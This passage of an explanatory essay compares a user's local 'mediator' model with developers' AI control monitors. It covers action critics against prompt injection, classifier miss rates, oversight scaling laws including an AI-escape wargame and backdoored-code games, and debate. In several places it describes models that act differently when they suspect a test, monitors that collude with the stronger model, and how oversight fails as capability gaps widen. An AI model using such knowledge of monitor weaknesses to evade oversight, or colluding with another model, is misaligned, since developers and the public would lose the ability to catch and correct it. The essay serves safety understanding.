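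Parker doesn't say whether the critic runs on the user's computer, only that it was built with Gemini, and uses "on-device" only for Chrome's detection of ordinary scams. Chrome does have a local model that might do the job. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* reports that Chrome installs a 4.27-gigabyte model on suitable desktops. But even if the critic ran locally, Google would supply both the critic and the planner it checks, so Joan would have to trust Google for both.

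The announcement gives no recall or false positive rate for the critic. The closest outside test is *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026), which examined seven browsers with AI agents in January and February 2026. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's content. In Chrome with Gemini, the researchers found conditions that would let a malicious page bypass this rule through the agent if a planted instruction succeeded. They carried out the full attack only on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, and did not test whether Chrome's critic would stop it.

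### A similar critic in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a critic of this kind in the company's coding agent. The critic is a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. It also doesn't read the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to approve a bad action. AlignmentCheck, by contrast, reads the agent's reasoning. When Anthropic added the tool results and the agent's explanations, its classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. When the classifier was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly asked for.

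The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the same model reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real ones) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unauthorised actions missed (52 real ones) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 synthetic ones) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

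The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it let through roughly one in nine of the unauthorised actions that the first stage caught. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's history.

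False alarms do little harm here because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and asks the user.

These results don't show that a small model could do this job. The classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large hosted model, and Anthropic tuned it more for overeager agents and honest mistakes than for attacks. A local critic would read less than a mediator that screens web pages, which should help. But it would still have to judge what the user had agreed to, and even Sonnet 4.6 often got that wrong.

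### Limits behind the detector

Companies that build detectors mostly present them as one layer of several. Chennabasappa and colleagues call LlamaFirewall a "final layer of defense". Google's security team says in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) that prompt injection can't be solved once and then left alone. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. Such stories contain little that a detector would flag if it looks for suspicious strings.

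The other layers limit what a fooled agent can do. For each task, Chrome keeps a list of the sites the agent may act on, and models that never see web content decide which sites to add. Ordinary code stops the agent from opening web addresses it has made up, since these could carry private data out. Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens a banking or medical site, and the agent is supposed to ask before it buys something or sends a message.

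Such questions protect only users who read them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. If 99% of a detector's alarms were false, Joan would learn to approve without reading, so it is better for the agent to skip flagged pages than to ask her about each one.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a limit that doesn't depend on detection. As Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) summarises it, an agent should have at most two of three properties in any session until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection:

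- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Joan's agent could read the web and her medical file if it had no way to send anything out. Alternatively, it could read the web and book appointments if it had no access to the file. Ordinary code can enforce either limit, as CaMeL's policies do for single tool calls. The rule is harder to apply to an email assistant, which reads messages from strangers, has access to the rest of the inbox and sends replies. To comply, it would have to give up one of these, for example by leaving its replies as drafts for Joan to send.

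## Comparison with AI control

Detectors and action critics mostly guard against outsiders who fool an otherwise honest model. *AI control* addresses a worse case, in which the strong model itself may be working against the people who run it. In the founding proposal, *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues suggest that developers plan for this case and have a weaker, trusted model monitor the stronger one.

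Developers also train their models to have good aims, but they can't be sure that the training has worked. Control should still help if it hasn't, so developers need evidence that a model could do little harm even if it tried.

Joan's arrangement looks much the same, with a weak trusted model next to a strong untrusted one, but the purposes differ.

| | User's mediator | Developer's monitor |
|---|---|---|
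| Protects whom, from whom | One user, from a curious provider, an outside attacker or a misbehaving remote model | The developer and the public, from the developer's own model |
| What "trusted" means | It acts for the user and keeps the user's data on the device | It is too weak, or too well disposed, to conspire with the stronger model |
| Who runs it | The user, on a laptop or phone | The developer, in a data centre |
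| What it sees | The user's private text and whatever the remote model sends back | The strong model's actions, often its written reasoning, and sometimes its internal activity |
| Whether the other side adapts | A provider can reanalyse stored text for years, and an attacker can try new wordings | The model may behave differently when it expects someone to be watching |
| What one failure costs | A disclosed fact, a bad answer or an unwanted action | Possibly harm that nobody can reverse |

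A mediator's work overlaps with AI control when it checks the remote model's answers and proposed actions. But much of a mediator's work has no counterpart in AI control. A developer has no reason to hide Joan's operation from its own model, so its monitor doesn't mask or rewrite her question.

### Trusted by whom

A monitor that a developer trusts may read everything Joan writes, so to her it is another system on the provider's side with access to her text. Her own mediator keeps her text local, but she probably has no evidence about how it would behave if a remote model tried to get its help.

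AI control also treats a model's weakness as part of the reason to trust it, because a model that can't plan a long deception is a safer monitor. Joan accepts a weak model only because it has to fit on her laptop.

The two kinds of protection can conflict. An enclave that hides Joan's prompt from the provider also hides it from the provider's monitor, so she loses whatever protection the monitor gives her, unless the monitor also runs inside the enclave.

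### One catch or every leak

A masking filter has to catch every identifier in a prompt, and even a filter with high recall often misses at least one when there are ten.

A developer may need to catch a misbehaving model only once, because they can then stop it and investigate. If a monitor catches 30% of harmful attempts and its misses are independent, the chance of catching at least one of ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A detector that would be useless for masking could therefore be valuable for AI control.

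This advantage depends on the early attempts doing limited damage. If the first attempt would cause irreversible harm, the developer has only a 30% chance of stopping it. The monitor may also miss attempts for a common reason, such as never recognising a certain kind of action, and then ten attempts give it hardly a better chance of catching the AI than one. And its false positive rate has to be low enough for people to take its alarms seriously.

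### How developers watch their models now

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automated layers and a human response. The first layer is a set of *activation probes*, small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model as it works. The second is a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, the third is an investigative agent, and the fourth is an automated investigation. As in the two-stage screening of web pages, the checks that use the least compute come first.

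OpenAI tests the monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. The evaluation group METR and the control researchers at Redwood Research red-teamed the system as it stood on 21 July and found several new vulnerabilities (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring as one of several safeguards, along with alignment training, sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) and safeguards that block actions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates after-the-fact monitoring from measures that stop an action in advance, such as sandboxes, blocking classifiers and reviews of proposed code changes.

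That distinction also matters for a mediator. A developer can review an agent's work an hour later and undo a bad change, and Joan can do the same with a draft letter on her laptop. But her mediator can't retrieve a prompt containing her name after sending it, so it has to finish all its checks on outgoing text first.

Anthropic is more confident that its models are safe than that its safeguards would work if they weren't. It considers unknown, severe misalignment across a model's whole behaviour very unlikely, but if a model were misaligned in this way, it thinks catastrophic harm is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It considers mitigation likely when the misalignment is already known or appears only in certain contexts.

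### Looking inside the model

Most monitoring relies on what a model does and writes, but what models write may be becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites this as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, now gives more weight to safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

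A capability gap can weaken oversight even if the overseer's judgement is good, because the stronger model may not need to write as much down, which leaves the overseer less to judge.

Anthropic's response is to read the model's *activations*, the internal numbers from which it computes its output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to do this. One model turns an activation into a text description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from only that text. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. The training doesn't require the description to be readable or true, though in tests the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

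Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. This matters for oversight because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses the same problem with fixed tests, and adds adversarial audits and monitoring during training and use.

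Both models in the pair start as copies of the model under study, which narrows the capability gap between the interpreter and its subject. But this means the interpreter is hardly a *trusted* model in the sense used in AI control. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods.

Joan has none of this access. A remote model normally sends her text, not activations, so her mediator has to judge that text or the action it proposes. She could benefit indirectly, because the researchers also released trained versions for popular open models. Someone with the right skills might use one to examine the kind of model she runs as a mediator.

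The user also has to rely on the developer's own account of how good its monitoring is. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing a measure of how well people can oversee and interrupt the company's agents. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify this measure. Developers themselves still have much to learn about monitoring. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful techniques could degrade.

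### What a rating gap means

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how an overseer's chances change with the capability gap. They used *Elo ratings*, which come from chess and turn a difference in ratings into a probability of winning. If the overseer has rating *E*_G and its adversary has rating *E*_H, the overseer wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400))

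An overseer wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal, 36% when it is 100 points behind, 24% when it is 200 points behind, and about 9% when it is 400 points behind.

These ratings measure skill in the game, which may not match general ability exactly. Engels and colleagues therefore gave each model three ratings. The general one came from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. The other two came from the model's results as an overseer and as an adversary when paired with other models in each game.

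The researchers expected skill at a game to rise with general ability only within a certain range, because a model below that range can't play at all and one above it gains nothing from extra ability. They tested this with a counting game in which two players take turns adding one to four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who always leaves the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can't lose. The models' results roughly followed the expected pattern, with the stronger models levelling off once they had found this strategy.

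Some of a mediator's jobs probably have a ceiling of this sort. Hsu and Berlin's detector of personal identifiers, for example, hardly improved when they made it larger. If a weak model is already near the ceiling, it can do the job well despite the remote model's greater ability.

### Four oversight games

The main experiments used four games. In Mafia, five villagers talk and vote to find the hidden Mafia player among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two opposing models is right. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a hidden fault that another model put into a program. In Wargames, a fictional AI tries to escape from a company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens.

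| Game | Overseer, as its general ability rises | Adversary, as its general ability rises | Estimated oversight success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Improves | Improves, but less | 13.5% |
| Debate | Improves | Hardly changes | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Improves slightly | Improves a lot | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Improves | Hardly changes | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is far higher than the rest partly because a judge who guesses gets 50%, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. The Wargames figure is close to the formula's 9% only by coincidence, because the table uses the gap in general ability.

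The success rates are also projections from straight lines that Engels and colleagues fitted to the results, assuming that no model reaches a ceiling. In the code games, even the strongest adversaries hardly exceeded 50% against the weakest reviewers. An oversight success rate of 10% therefore corresponds to a wider gap than any the researchers observed. More capable adversaries did better mainly because their altered programs worked more often. When a program worked, the reviewer was no more likely to miss the fault if a stronger model had written it.

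The slopes of the lines may be more useful than the percentages. In the range where ability pays off, the overseer's deficit is

*E*_H − *E*_G = *c* + *m*_H · *g*_H − *m*_G · *g*_G

where *g*_H and *g*_G are the general ratings of the adversary and the overseer, *m*_H and *m*_G are the points each gains in the game for every general point, and *c* is a constant that depends on which side the game favours.

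Suppose Joan keeps the same mediator while remote models gain 100 general points. If *m*_H is 1, her mediator's chance of winning a previously even contest falls from 50% to 36%. If *m*_H is close to 0, that chance barely changes. A developer whose model improves can at least try to improve the monitor as well, but Joan can improve her mediator only as far as her laptop allows.

More capable attackers seem to be much better at re-identifying people from cleaned text. On the interviews that Presidio had masked, GPT-4.1 Mini named 26.6% of the speakers and Kimi K3 named 85.3%. Under the Elo formula, this makes Kimi K3 about 480 points stronger as an attacker against the same defence. In POLAR-Bench, by contrast, changing the questioner made little difference, although none of the questioners planned its own attack.

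Engels and colleagues' games are simple, and the models acted as adversaries because they were instructed to. A model whose training had given it hostile aims might play differently. Role-playing an escape is also very different from carrying one out. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are more informative about how oversight depends on the task than about any model now in use.

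Newer evidence on judging real work supports the same conclusion. The small models that Suvarna and colleagues tested were worse than GLM-5.2 at recognising successful attempts at command-line tasks. One of the small models, not an adversary, produced those attempts, so deception did not cause the judges' difficulty.

### Overseeing in steps

A developer might divide a wide capability gap into several smaller ones. In *nested* oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probability of overall success is the product of the probabilities for each step.

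Whether adding an intermediate overseer helps depends on the oversight game. Suppose Elo ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability, and two models of equal ability are evenly matched. Overseeing a model 400 points stronger in one step then succeeds 9.1% of the time. If an intermediate model splits the gap into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24% of the time, but both succeed only 5.8% of the time.

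If the game favours the overseer by 400 points when both have the same ability, one step is an even contest. With two steps, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Adding more steps lowers the chance that all of them succeed. Engels and colleagues find that, in general, intermediate steps help when the task favours the overseer and hurt when it favours the adversary.

Joan can't build such a chain to a remote model. She can't retrain the model or look inside it, and even if it passed one check, that wouldn't make its owner keep her data private.

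Repetition matters for both of them. If each occasion has an independent probability *p* of failure, the number of occasions after which a failure is as likely as not is

log(½) / log(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 1%, this is about 69. Engels and colleagues use the same calculation for a developer who could permanently lose control of an AI system after any single failure. If Joan's mediator leaks something in 1% of her requests, she also has an even chance of at least one leak after 69 requests. But she would lose one more detail and could carry on, perhaps with a better filter.

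### Debate with a weak judge

Joan's mediator can't tell whether a rehabilitation plan is safe for someone on warfarin. It might do better if two strong models argued about the plan, because recognising a good objection can be easier than thinking of one.

In Engels and colleagues' version, two models argue opposite sides of a question for three rounds, each with access to everything said so far. The judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner. If the question is about an article, the judge can't see the article, so it is in a similar position to a mediator that has to assess an argument without the knowledge behind it.

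On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges chose the right side more often, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. The results were similar on questions about long texts and on logic problems. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, neither the judge's ability nor the debaters' made much difference. In earlier experiments cited by Engels and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues (2024) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that a judge can become more accurate by interacting with a stronger model.

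Judges don't seem to do worse as debaters get better at arguing, which is good news about persuasion. But weak judges still do poorly, and the estimate for a 400-point gap is only 1.7 points above guessing.

Debate also needs debaters who really oppose each other. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that one side of a question may be easier to argue whether or not it is true. Joan could ask models from two companies to criticise each other's plans, which might make cooperation less likely. But both companies would then receive her question, and if the mediator rewrote it badly, both models would get the same inaccurate description of the patient.

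### Whether models make the same mistakes

A second opinion is useful only if it goes wrong in different places from the first. Suppose each of two checkers misses a share *m* of the bad answers, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. The share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρ* · *m*(1 − *m*)

If two checkers each miss 10% of problems and their misses are independent, 1% of problems get past both. That rises to 5.5% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. If the correlation is 1, they miss the same problems and the second checker adds nothing.

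Some results suggest that weaker models mostly repeat the failures of stronger ones and add their own. If Wen and Li's figures for text masked by Presidio are right, the other 11 attackers identified nobody that Kimi K3 had missed. A mediator that tests its text with several weak guessers instead of one might likewise gain less than expected.

In another case, using a weak model alongside a strong one would have worked well. In Wang and Mannby's simulated test, two strong models always accepted a forged document that Llama 3.1 8B accepted in only 8% of cases. The strong models never accepted bare assertions, which often fooled Llama. A rule that required both Llama and a strong model to accept a claim would have accepted the forged document in at most 8% of cases and the bare assertions in none. It would also have rejected any true claim that either model wrongly rejected, and these figures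 don't show how often that would happen.

The source of a mediator's training data may affect how well it can check a remote model. Zhang and colleagues, and Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, trained small models on examples written by GPT-4o. Such a model may be very good at hiding details, but it could have picked up some of GPT-4o's blind spots, which would make it a poor choice for checking GPT-4o's answers. Developers face a further risk from similarity, because a monitor that shares the stronger model's hidden aims might deliberately let a harmful action pass. Making the monitor more skilled at its task would not correct this.
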